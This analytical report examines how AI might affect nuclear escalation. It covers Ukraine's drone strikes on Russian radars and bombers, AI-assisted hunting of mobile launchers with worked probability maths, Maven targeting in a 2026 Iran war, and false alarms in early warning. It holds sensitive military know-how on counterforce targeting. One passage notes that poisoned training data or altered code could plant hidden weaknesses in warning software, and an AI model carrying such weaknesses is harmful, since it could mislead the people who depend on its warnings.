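Some American observers think China deliberately mixes its nuclear and conventional forces so that the United States will hesitate to attack the conventional ones. A 2020 article in The Diplomat described the DF-26's ambiguity as deliberate. Chinese experts generally deny this, and China's tradition of keeping nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades supports them. Li Bin and Tong Zhao, two Chinese experts who co-wrote the 2018 paper, take a middle position that seems the most plausible. They argue that China did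 not set out to entangle its forces but has found entanglement useful and is now reluctant to undo it.

Ambiguity can deter an attack only if American commanders know about it and care. If they were losing aircraft and ships to DF-26s, they might decide to accept the risk.

### Drones against Russian radars

Ukraine has provided the first real tests of what happens when a country attacks a nuclear power's warning system and bombers during a conventional war. On 23 May 2024, Ukrainian drones struck the early-warning radar station at Armavir, in southern Russia. Satellite pictures showed damage to one of the station's two radars. Three days later, a drone flew more than 1,500 kilometres to attack another station near Orsk, close to the border with Kazakhstan, but public pictures showed no clear damage. No public evidence shows that AI guided the drones in either attack.

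Ukraine and the United States disagreed about whether the radars were a conventional target. A Ukrainian official said the aim was to make it harder for Russia to track Ukrainian military activity in the south. American officials said the stations had not supported Russia's war, and worried that Moscow would think its ability to deter the United States was under attack. Since the two allies shared intelligence every day and still disagreed, Russia could easily have doubted the conventional explanation.

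The attacks came close to a condition that Russia had set for using nuclear weapons. Its 2020 doctrine allowed nuclear use after an attack on critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. But Russia took no visible nuclear step in response to either attack. It was holding an exercise with its shorter-range nuclear forces at the time, but it had announced the exercise earlier that month and begun it on 21 May, two days before the Armavir strike.

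Russia may not have thought the damage met the condition. Armavir is one of about ten early-warning sites and faces south, towards the Mediterranean and the Middle East. American land-based missiles would come over the Arctic, which other radars cover. The damage could have weakened Russia's warning of missiles from submarines to the south, but Russia could still detect missiles from other directions.

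### The attack on Russia's bombers

Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers a year later did more damage. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 small drones from trucks smuggled deep into Russia. They hit aircraft at several bases, from the Murmansk region in the Arctic to the Irkutsk region in Siberia. Some of the bombers could carry nuclear cruise missiles, but Russia had been using the same types of bomber to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. This gave Ukraine an obvious reason for the attack that was unrelated to nuclear weapons.

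The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, or 34 percent of Russia's cruise-missile carriers. American officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. The SBU's figures imply a fleet of about 120, so by the American estimate the attack destroyed roughly 8 percent of it. Russia keeps most of its long-range nuclear warheads on land-based missiles and submarines, which the attack did not hit.

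AI seems to have had a supporting role. Human operators flew the drones over Russian mobile phone networks. According to the SBU, a drone that lost its signal could switch to software that followed a planned route and completed the attack. The SBU has not said how many drones did this. If the software worked as described, it made drones more likely to reach their target aircraft, but people had chosen those targets months earlier.

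By then Russia had widened the conditions in its doctrine. The November 2024 version kept the condition about critical sites and added that Russia would treat aggression by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state took part in or supported it. Since Ukraine had American, British and French support, Russia could have used this wording to justify a nuclear threat against any of those three countries.

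Russia did not do so. Its negotiators met Ukraine's in Istanbul the next day and agreed to exchange prisoners. President Putin told President Trump on 4 June that he would have to respond, and on 6 June Russia fired more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles at Ukraine, all conventional. It also appears to have moved some of its bombers to more distant bases. Acton and his co-authors had expected Russia to protect its nuclear forces this way, but had also feared it might issue nuclear threats to stop such attacks.

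### How much does Russian restraint prove?

Sceptics can point to other attacks on nuclear powers by countries without nuclear weapons, none of which led to nuclear use. *The Potentially Revolutionary Impact of Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (Sauer, 2024) lists several: Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and in 2024 Iran fired missiles at Israel and Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region. The attacks on Russia's radars and bombers add to this evidence because the targets were part of its nuclear forces.

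*Pathways to Disaster* (2023), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, called inadvertent nuclear escalation a "serious, and underrated" feature of the stand-off between Russia and NATO. It cited the entanglement of Russia's nuclear and conventional forces and the poor state of its command systems, which were already under attack. Russia later suffered attacks on some of its most sensitive equipment but kept its response conventional, which is evidence against the gloomiest forecasts. It shows at least that damage to a nuclear radar does not automatically lead to a nuclear crisis, even if the owner's doctrine lists such damage as grounds for nuclear use.

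But two cases cannot rule out a substantial risk. If each such attack had a 10 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, there would still be an 81 percent chance that neither of two attacks did.

Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders did not have to wonder whether it had struck the Armavir radar to clear the way for a nuclear attack of its own. They could have feared that the United States would take advantage of the gap in radar coverage, but American forces were not fighting Russia and American officials had openly criticised the radar strikes. The fears that Acton described therefore had little basis in either attack, because Russia had good reasons not to misread the attacker's intent and had lost too little to doubt that it could retaliate.

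This reply has limits, because Russian officials often say they are fighting NATO in Ukraine. If they believed this, their restraint would be more reassuring, but it's hard to know how much of it is propaganda.

India's strike on the Nur Khan air base in May 2025 came closer to testing those fears, because the base is near the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan responded with conventional weapons and accepted a ceasefire on 10 May. Its military had announced a meeting of the authority that controls its nuclear weapons, although the defence minister then denied that the meeting had happened. Pakistan may have been signalling that it saw a nuclear danger, but it did not act as if it was about to lose its arsenal. India had not hit the headquarters, and the fighting was brief.

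A war between NATO and Russia would probably strain nuclear command much more. In his 2019 essay, Acton noted that NATO had few troops in the Baltic states and would need time to bring in more. He expected the United States to gain that time with conventional strikes deep inside Russia, including on command and warning systems. Russia might then lose several radars and command posts within days, to an enemy that already had nuclear-armed submarines at sea.

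## Could AI help conventional weapons destroy nuclear forces?

The Russian bombers that Ukraine hit in June 2025 stood in the open at known bases. Mobile missile launchers and submarines are harder to attack because they move and hide, and several nuclear powers rely on them to survive a first strike. A conventional missile may be accurate enough to destroy a launcher, but it will miss if the launcher has moved in the half hour since it was found. AI could make hidden weapons easier to find and shorten the time between finding one and hitting it.

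### Finding a launcher

A mobile launcher is a large truck, and an attacker has to pick it out from many thousands of others. Classifiers can search satellite pictures much faster than human analysts. A University of Missouri team trained one to recognise suspected anti-aircraft missile sites in pictures of China, according to a Chinese-language paper by two Shanghai academics, *The Impact of US AI-Enabled Armaments on China–US Strategic Stability* (Ding and Jiang, 2025; title translated). Anti-aircraft sites often stay in one place and have a distinctive layout, so they are easier to find than a truck under a camouflage net.

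Searching for rare targets also produces many false alarms. Suppose an attacker divides its pictures into a million squares, of which 100 contain a launcher. A classifier that recognises 95 percent of launchers and mislabels one empty square in 1,000 would flag 95 launchers and about 1,000 empty squares, so fewer than one alert in ten would be correct.

Combining data from different sensors can remove most of those errors. If radio intercepts or radar images confirmed 90 percent of the real launchers but only 1 percent of the false alarms, the attacker would be left with about 86 launchers and ten false alarms. But that improvement depends on the sensors making different mistakes, and a decoy with the right shape, heat and radio signals could fool all of them.

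Software could also predict where a launcher will go next. Heavy launchers need roads and bridges that can bear their weight, and crews may return to sites they have used in exercises. Citing American research from 2015, Ding and Jiang describe stealth drones that secretly drop sensors and software that turns the readings into a constantly updated picture of where mobile missiles are based and how they patrol. But crews have good reason to behave differently in a war, so predictions based on peacetime exercises could fail.

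After locating a launcher, the attacker has to choose a weapon to hit it. An optimisation program can compare every available missile with every known target, allowing for range, flight time and the chance of a hit, and recalculate whenever a new sighting arrives. Ding and Jiang cite a 2020 report that a Carnegie Mellon University team, working closely with the US military, had used AI and satellites to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

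### How far a launcher can go

If a launcher moves at speed v for time t after a sensor last detected it, it could be anywhere in a circle with area

A = π(vt)²

The area grows with the square of the delay. At 50 kilometres an hour, it grows like this:

| Delay | Greatest distance | Search area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 4.2 km | 55 sq km |
| 10 minutes | 8.3 km | 218 sq km |
| 20 minutes | 16.7 km | 873 sq km |
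| 30 minutes | 25 km | 1,960 sq km |
| 60 minutes | 50 km | 7,850 sq km |

Cutting the delay from 30 minutes to five therefore makes the area 36 times smaller. The circle is an upper limit, since mountains, rivers and weak bridges would rule out much of it.

The delay begins when the sensor records the launcher, not when an analyst notices it. It includes the time to send and interpret the data, the time to choose a weapon and authorise its use, and the missile's flight time. AI can shorten the first two, and a hypersonic missile can shorten the flight time. The next table assumes that the missile flies 1,000 kilometres and that the attacker does not see the launcher again.

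| Missile | Detection and decision | Flight | Search area on arrival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary cruise missile | 10 minutes | 67 minutes | 12,900 sq km |
| Ordinary cruise missile | 2 minutes | 67 minutes | 10,400 sq km |
| Hypersonic missile | 10 minutes | 8 minutes | 710 sq km |
| Hypersonic missile | 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 220 sq km |

Saving eight minutes on detection and decision shrinks the search area by only a fifth for the cruise missile, but by more than two-thirds for the hypersonic one. AI and fast missiles therefore make each other more useful. A ballistic missile would take about the same time as a glider to cover 1,000 kilometres, so the missile doesn't have to be a glider.

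Even 55 square kilometres is far too large to attack blindly. If a conventional warhead could wreck any launcher within 50 metres, covering that area would take about 7,000 warheads. The missile would need either its own sensor to find the launcher at the end of its flight or an updated position from a satellite or aircraft. A nuclear warhead can destroy a launcher from much farther away, so better surveillance makes nuclear counterforce easier well before it makes conventional counterforce practical.

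An attacker that could track a truck-mounted launcher continuously would have less need for a fast missile. Even a slow drone with a camera could circle overhead, follow the launcher and strike it. Speed would still help if the crew was about to fire or drive into a tunnel.

### Maven in the Iran war

The best recent evidence on AI-assisted targeting comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, a system that began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to analyse large amounts of video and now runs on Palantir software. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

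That rate is remarkable, but it measures how many targets a military can process, not how quickly it can hit a moving one. A force could strike 1,000 buildings in a day from a list it had spent years preparing. To hit a mobile launcher, it would have to strike within minutes of a new sighting, and the total of 1,000 does not show how often that happened.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,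 said in June that a human makes the final decision. He did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Even if Palantir is right about its software, a faster system would still be dangerous because it would act on outdated records sooner. A program that correctly matches a missile to an outdated record will send the missile to the wrong place. In a war with a nuclear power, a similar mistake might destroy a nuclear launcher that an outdated record listed as conventional.

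### What Chinese researchers fear

Chris Buckley, the New York Times's chief China correspondent, reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies of AI and nuclear weapons in an article published on 23 November 2026. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the main worry, which is that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster, leaving too few to retaliate. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the Times that Beijing expects AI to make it much harder for China's missiles to survive. Jacob Stokes of CNAS said the American lead in advanced chips adds to the concern.

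Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could use AI to cut its nuclear decision process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". A launcher moving at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 490 square kilometres after 15 minutes, but only within about five after 90 seconds. If that happened, moving would protect a launcher much less, although it could still get farther away during the American missile's flight.

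The researchers were writing about American decisions, and about something the United States might do rather than something it has done. Al Bayan (2026), an Emirati newspaper, overstated the claim in its account of the review, presenting 90 seconds as the time any government might have to decide in a nuclear crisis. Faster American decisions would not by themselves make a missile reach China sooner.

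Ding and Jiang argue that AI-assisted surveillance could expose China's missile bases and submarines, while AI in American missile defences could help stop any missiles that survived an attack. Washington might then see more advantage in striking first. They cite the Missile Defense Agency's work on using machine learning to track targets and tell them apart, and Pathfinder, a system that analyses data from northern warning radars. They also cite an American experiment in predicting the movements of submarines and missiles that might carry nuclear warheads.

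As is common in this literature, the Chinese studies take much of their evidence about American capabilities from American newspapers, trade magazines and officials' statements. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a SIPRI survey, Saalman (2026) notes that Western writing informs Chinese academic work on the subject. A hundred Chinese studies may therefore repeat a much smaller number of American claims. Noude (2026) points out in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* that the Times review does not show that AI can already locate China's missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones, and includes no official statement from Beijing.

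It's also hard to know how closely such studies reflect what China's leaders think. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Some Things You Need to Know about that New York Times Article*, a response to an earlier Times story about Chinese nuclear strategy, warned that readers have to consider each author's qualifications and intended audience. An academic who wants funding for Chinese military AI, for example, has a reason to stress the American threat. But Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the Times that the risks weigh heavily in Beijing's calculations. The worry has lasted since at least 2018, when, according to Saalman, a Tsinghua report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng discussed Chinese and Russian concern about American technology for tracking mobile launchers.

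### China's own military AI

China is developing many of the same tools. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024 to learn what it wanted from AI in areas such as surveillance, command and targeting. These requests are better evidence of the military's priorities than academic articles, but they do not prove that working systems followed. Integrating AI into the armed forces is a top priority for Xi Jinping, according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026).

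The Times review found studies of how AI could help Chinese hypersonic and ballistic missiles get past American defences, Noude reports. Saalman's survey lists the DF-26 missile and hypersonic gliders among the weapons in which China has used AI for precise guidance and manoeuvring. If such work succeeded, China would need fewer surviving missiles to be sure that some would reach the United States, so it ought to be less afraid of an American first strike.

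Chinese surveillance might also threaten American nuclear forces, but less directly. The United States has no mobile land-based nuclear missiles. Its silos are in known places and its missile submarines hide at sea, so AI that could recognise missile trucks would be of little use against either. AI surveillance would be more useful to China for finding the ships and aircraft that would fight a conventional war over Taiwan.

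### Why disarming a nuclear power is so hard

An attacker trying to prevent retaliation has to destroy nearly everything. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. On average five would survive. If each attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying all 100 is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 percent. Even a 50 percent chance of destroying them all would require a success rate of 99.3 percent against each launcher.

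A 95 percent success rate is very hard to achieve because the attacker must find, track and hit each launcher. If each step had a 95 percent chance of success, the attacker would destroy only about 86 percent of the launchers, leaving about 14 percent. AI would mostly help with finding and tracking. Missiles could still malfunction, and air defences could shoot them down.

Attacks on different launchers would not succeed or fail independently. If an attacker learned to recognise a feature that all the launchers shared, it might find every one, so total success would be more likely than the calculation indicates. But a single good method of hiding could also save the whole force. The attacker would have to commit without knowing which would happen, and it couldn't rehearse the attack on the real force.

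Missile defences might stop some of the warheads fired by surviving launchers. If five launchers each fired one warhead and the defences stopped half, two or three would still get through. In 1958, Mao told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany (Zhang 2026, *China’s Nuclear Buildup*). An American president would need an extraordinary reason to accept even that much retaliation, though one who believed a nuclear attack was already coming might still want to reduce its size.

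The defender can also use AI to hide. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, a study published by the Australian Department of Defence, argued that machine learning finds things in a cluttered background better and much faster than people do, but that an opponent can fool it. AI would therefore be useful for both finding things and deceiving an opponent. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (January 2026), Burdette and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, advised the American military to look for ways to use AI in deception and in operations that rely on large numbers of weapons.

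Decoys have long been a problem for forces hunting mobile missile launchers. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew many sorties looking for Iraq's mobile Scud missiles. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, a study commissioned by the US Air Force, found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed any Scud launchers, as opposed to decoys and other vehicles that looked similar. Sensors and software are far better now, so the same hunt would probably be more successful. But decoys can improve too, and the attacker may not learn which targets were fake until real missiles appear.

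The Tsinghua report listed several ways to protect nuclear forces from AI-assisted surveillance. A country could deceive the enemy's software, attack the sensors or make its own silos harder to destroy. Strengthening silos is the least provocative of these because it leaves the enemy's nuclear warning system intact, while an attack on the enemy's satellites might damage that system. Chen and Zhu acknowledged that measures to protect nuclear forces could deepen mistrust and lead to accidental escalation.

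### Silos, submarines and small arsenals

AI adds little to the search for silos because satellites can already locate them. The difficulty is destroying them all at once. China has built about 320 new silos in three desert fields since 2020, according to Zhang. An attacker unsure which ones contained missiles would have to hit them all, which would take more than 300 expensive hypersonic missiles with enough range to reach the deserts and enough accuracy to destroy a silo.

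AI might help an attacker find submarines by picking out their faint sound from the noise of the sea, or by combining weak signals from many sensors. But a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 181,000 square kilometres a day after the attacker last detected it, an area larger than Greece. A conventional hypersonic missile couldn't do much to a submerged submarine even if the attacker found it, because an ordinary warhead exploding at the surface wouldn't reach it. Ships, aircraft or other submarines would have to get close enough to use torpedoes.

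Submarines protect some countries better than others. China test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026, but Zhang considers the sea-based part of its arsenal one of the limits on its nuclear expansion. If China's submarines are easier to find than American ones, its land-based missiles matter more, and so does any technology that could expose those missiles.

In their 2025 SIPRI paper, Chernavskikh and Palayer conclude that large and varied arsenals will probably remain fairly secure in the near term. Even with AI, an attacker would need enough weapons to destroy submarines, silo fields and several air bases. They are more worried about countries with smaller and less varied forces, such as India, Pakistan and North Korea. Force size helps to explain why. With the same 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher as in the earlier calculation, an attacker would have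 a 0.6 percent chance of destroying all the launchers in a force of 100, but a 36 percent chance in a force of 20.

An attacker with a 36 percent chance of destroying all 20 launchers would still face a 64 percent chance of nuclear retaliation. But those odds would also worry the government that owned the launchers. It might give local commanders more freedom to fire, or keep warheads on its missiles in peacetime. Either step would make an accident or unauthorised launch more likely, even if nobody attacked.

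### When belief is enough

A country may act on a threat that does not exist. Suppose China had 100 launchers and thought it needed at least 20 of them to survive an attack. If an American attack would destroy half of them, China would have 50 left and could wait. But if its leaders believed that AI would let the United States destroy 90, they would expect only 10 to survive, and they would have the same reasons to act early as if the threat were real.

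Chen and Zhu likewise argued in their 2018 report that AI only has to weaken the credibility of retaliation, not make it impossible, to put leaders under pressure to strike first. Government Executive's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts RAND convened that year were similarly concerned that faster analysis of more data could change what countries believe about their nuclear forces.

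The fullest attempt to explain how such beliefs could lead to nuclear war comes from Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*. Johnson takes the three causes that Posen identified in the Cold War and asks how AI might affect each:

- **The security dilemma.** A military might develop AI-assisted weapons to defend itself against conventional missiles, while its rival sees a threat to its nuclear forces. When the rival reacts, the first country may see unprovoked aggression instead of a response to its own behaviour.
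- **The fog of war.** Faster operations and more information could put extra strain on leaders who already have a poor picture of events.
- **Offensive plans.** Armed forces that depend on digital systems have a reason to attack the enemy's systems before losing their own, so a technology that makes a force more powerful can also make both sides keener to strike first.

Johnson argues that a new technology affects escalation only by changing what governments expect of each other in battle. The model can therefore help explain China's fears even if AI works less well than its makers promise. But it is a theory built from Cold War scholarship and hypothetical cases. It explains how AI could increase the risk but doesn't estimate by how much, and its reasoning would apply to almost any weapon that frightened an opponent.

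Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that AI might embolden a country to attack its rival's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. A president who had watched software help strike 1,000 targets in a day might overestimate what it could do against hidden launchers. Military advisers would know about decoys and malfunctions, but they would have trouble judging the odds because no one has tried to disarm a nuclear power.

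China might struggle to protect its launchers without alarming the United States. Moving them out of their garrisons makes them harder to hit with a preplanned attack. But according to Al Bayan's account of the Times review, Brown warned that the United States might become able to strike as soon as it detected the missiles moving. If Chinese leaders believed this, they would have to choose between leaving the launchers where American planners expected them and risking an attack by moving them.

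It is also harder to reassure a rival about software than about missiles. Inspectors can count silos and submarines, but Ding and Jiang point out that military AI can run on ordinary computers and change quickly, and that outsiders may not understand how a model works even if they can examine it. The United States could promise not to use AI to hunt Chinese nuclear launchers, but China would have no good way to check, partly because the same program that finds conventional launchers could find nuclear ones.

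### China's growing arsenal

China's nuclear arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, when it had about 290 warheads, but AI cannot be the main reason. Zhang says China decided on the scale of the expansion during the military reforms of 2015–16, before most of the research that the Times reviewed. He argues that the strongest motive was fear that American counterforce weapons and missile defences could leave China unable to retaliate. AI may have added to a fear that long-range conventional weapons had already created.

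Other analysts think the expansion reflects greater ambitions. A paper from the National Defense University, which trains American officers, calls it "almost certain" that China has aims beyond defensive deterrence. The paper's argument is that China is building far more than it thought it needed when the American and Russian arsenals were much larger. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that international experts disagreed about whether new military threats explained the growth. China could have both motives, since a force that can survive an attack can also help to intimidate a neighbour.

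If fear is an important motive, American work on AI-assisted counterforce could partly defeat its own purpose by leading China to build more missiles, which would give the United States more targets to find. Noude reports that, according to the Times, the same fear might make China less willing to limit its arsenal. But a larger arsenal should also make China more confident of surviving an attack, as Montgomery and Yoshihara argued.

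China is moving towards launch on warning, which would make its leaders less likely to wait during a crisis. Missiles already launched would be safe from any search for their launchers, however good the attacker's AI was. But China would be relying on its sensors to identify a real nuclear attack within a few minutes.

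## Does AI make early warning of a missile attack more reliable?

A country that plans to launch on warning has to trust both its sensors and the software that interprets their data. AI could make that software better at telling a missile from a reflection or a faulty reading. But nuclear attacks are so rare that most of the alarms from even an excellent system would be false in peacetime. The danger of those false alarms depends largely on whether the government can safely wait before responding.

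### What computers already do, and what AI would add

Computers have interpreted warning data since the 1950s. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a Federation of American Scientists study, begins its history with SAGE, an American air-defence network whose computers processed radar data and guided interceptors. The missile-warning radars that followed used automatic signal processing to pick out possible missiles from cluttered returns. By the 1970s, Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites were automatically separating the infrared signatures of missile plumes from the background.

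The US Space Force retired the last two DSP missile-warning satellites in September 2026, according to Albon's *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (2026). In Tracy and Wright's model, these older satellites could no longer detect a glider once it slowed down. Newer satellites, which send back more data, now provide missile warning.

People still decide what early-warning data mean, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could help them. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, so that operators would see fewer false tracks. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for unusual patterns in a sensor's readings that might reveal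 a fault.

Engineers choose how high a classifier's score must be to trigger an alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. Better software can reduce both errors, but someone still has to choose the balance between them.

Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that AI could give leaders longer to think by recognising a launch faster. Hays similarly expects clearer data to allow longer discussions among more decision-makers. But software can't shorten the wait for a second sensor. In the earlier example of a glider fired from 2,000 kilometres away, radar could not confirm the satellites' report for about seven minutes.

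### American, Russian and Chinese plans

The United States had not explicitly decided to use AI at the critical decision points of nuclear command, Hays wrote in January 2026. It is working on AI for the stages before those decisions. In September the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software to combine scattered sensor data into a constantly updated picture of missile and space threats. The unit said existing tools have trouble separating objects that are close together and keeping their models of threats current, according to Peck's *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026).

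AI could also enter early warning through missile defence. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported that military leaders see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. The U.S. Space Force wants to demonstrate interceptors in space by 2028 and says AI must help connect them to tracking satellites. A false track would waste some interceptors, which is far less serious than a mistaken nuclear launch. But if the shield and the nuclear warning centres used the same software, one error could affect both.

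Some of this work aims to predict a launch before it happens. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (June 2026) reports that AI is entering American systems for "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or strikes to try to stop missiles before they take off. The article draws on contract records and commanders' statements, so it is better evidence of what the military intends than of what its systems can do. Prediction is riskier than detection because a crew preparing for an exercise may look much like a crew preparing to fire, and a false prediction could lead the United States to attack another country's nuclear forces.

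Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, has said the first country to make full and responsible use of AI in areas such as sensing and command will have a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He also wants AI to reduce the risk of miscalculation. These aims could conflict if countries racing for the advantage had less time to test their systems.

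There is much less public evidence about AI in Russian or Chinese early warning. In written testimony to a House subcommittee, Gebara (2026) described a Chinese policy shift towards launch on warning, or "early-warning counterstrike". That shift would make China more dependent on its warning software, but it isn't evidence that the software uses AI. Russia may still have some form of the Soviet Perimeter system and, unlike the other four long-established nuclear powers, has made no public pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

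### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a warning system catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of days, or about once every three years. On an ordinary day, the chance of an attack is one in 100,000. Over ten million such days there would be about 100 attacks, and the system would catch 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

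P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.01

In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in 100. The calculation is then

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 0.91

The alarm is more believable because an attack was already more likely, even though the system is no more accurate. These rates are invented, but they show how much an alarm's credibility depends on the prior, meaning the chance of an attack before the alarm sounds.

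| Situation | Chance of attack that day | Days with a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peacetime | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Peacetime, better software | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 9% |
| Crisis | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 91% |
| Crisis, better software | 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 99% |
| Crisis, more false alarms | 1 in 100 | 1% | 50% |

Catching more attacks would barely make alarms more reliable. If the system caught 99.9 percent of attacks instead of 99 percent, a peacetime alarm would still be real only about 1 percent of the time. Reducing false alarms, which is the purpose of Northrop Grumman's software, would help much more, but even after a tenfold reduction, 10 out of 11 peacetime alarms would be false.

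The last row may best reflect the conditions of a real war. Jamming, damaged sensors and hundreds of conventional launches would give the software more chances to make mistakes, at a time when leaders would be more willing to believe its warnings.

Nobody can measure the prior probability of an attack, either. If leaders thought the chance of an attack that day was one in 100 when it was really one in 10,000, they would consider an alarm 91 percent likely to be real, but the correct figure would be about 9 percent. Better sensors would not reveal their mistake about the other side's intentions.

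Software can make a similar error if attacks are more common in its training data than in reality. Engineers might train a classifier on equal numbers of simulated attacks and quiet days. With the error rates above, and no correction for this mix, the classifier would report 99.9 percent confidence in an alarm that, in peacetime, had a 1 percent chance of being real. Engineers know how to make the correction, but they need an estimate of how often attacks really happen.

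### Learning from attacks that have never happened

Horowitz shares Klare's concern that engineers would have to train such software on simulated attacks. Engineers do have real data on rocket launches, from decades of missile tests, space flights and conventional wars, so AI should be better at recognising a launch than at recognising the start of a nuclear war.

New types of missile are a problem even for the easier task. Software that compares a plume with those of known missiles will do worst on the first flight of a missile with an unfamiliar engine. It might match the plume to the closest known type, or classify it as something other than a missile. A glider is harder still to identify, because it has no plume once it separates from its rocket. The software would have to recognise the glow of the glider's hot surface, which varies with speed and shape, and there have been few flights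 to train it on.

It would also take years to test whether a system's false-alarm rate is as low as its makers believe. Under a standard statistical rule, after *n* days without a false alarm, one can be 95 percent confident that false alarms happen on fewer than 3/*n* of days. Showing that the rate was below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 days, or more than eight years. Engineers could save time by running the software on old recordings. But even if it raised no false alarms on recordings from every day since the first DSP launch in 1970, that would only show, with the same confidence, that false alarms happened on fewer than about one day in 7,000. The recordings would also contain no data on missiles that didn't exist when they were made.

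An enemy could also try to cause errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that corrupted training data or altered code could create hidden weaknesses, and that deceptive inputs could distort the analysis of early-warning data. Testing might miss a weakness that appears only when the enemy sends a particular signal.

### Four false alarms

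On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a large Soviet attack because a technician had put a training tape into a live computer. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft and the airborne command post took off without the president. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided not to retaliate, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The group's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that the warning radars detected no attack either, and that some officers had been sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

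On 3 June 1980, American command posts received another warning of a Soviet strike. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that Minuteman crews again got preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews manned their aircraft. This time the displays made little sense, because large missile counts, such as 200 or 2,000, appeared suddenly and command centres saw different things at different times. The cause was a faulty chip, according to a Pentagon briefing published by the National Security Archive.

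The military then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. It also kept voice lines open between the warning centres so that officers could quickly identify a false display, according to a memo released by the National Security Archive. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) records that Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter to be prepared for another false alert but said that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis. Time reports that Brown saw "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. Brown was too confident, but the safeguards had worked twice in seven months.

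The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian one of 1995 had different causes. AI might have helped with some of these errors but not others:

| Year | Cause | What stopped it | What AI might have changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1979 | Training tape in a live computer | Satellites and radars showed no attack | Probably little, since the tape imitated a real attack |
| 1980 | Faulty chip | Command centres saw conflicting displays | A simple consistency check would have been enough |
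| 1983 | Software misread sunlight | Too few missiles, no visible launch and a system known for false alarms | Better classification might have prevented it |
| 1995 | Unfamiliar Norwegian rocket, and lost notice of its launch | It was a single rocket, and its path led away from Russia | Software might have matched the notice to the radar track |

The strongest case for AI is the 1983 false alarm, which came from a recognition error in the software. In 1995, a classifier might have been no better than the radar operators at recognizing the rocket, and it would have helped more to get Norway's notice of the launch to those operators.

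### Two sensors, one program

In 1979, a faulty computer displayed a missile attack that wasn't happening, while the satellites and radars were working normally. Officers could discover the mistake by checking the sensors separately. Software that combines data from all the sensors into one picture could make such checks harder.

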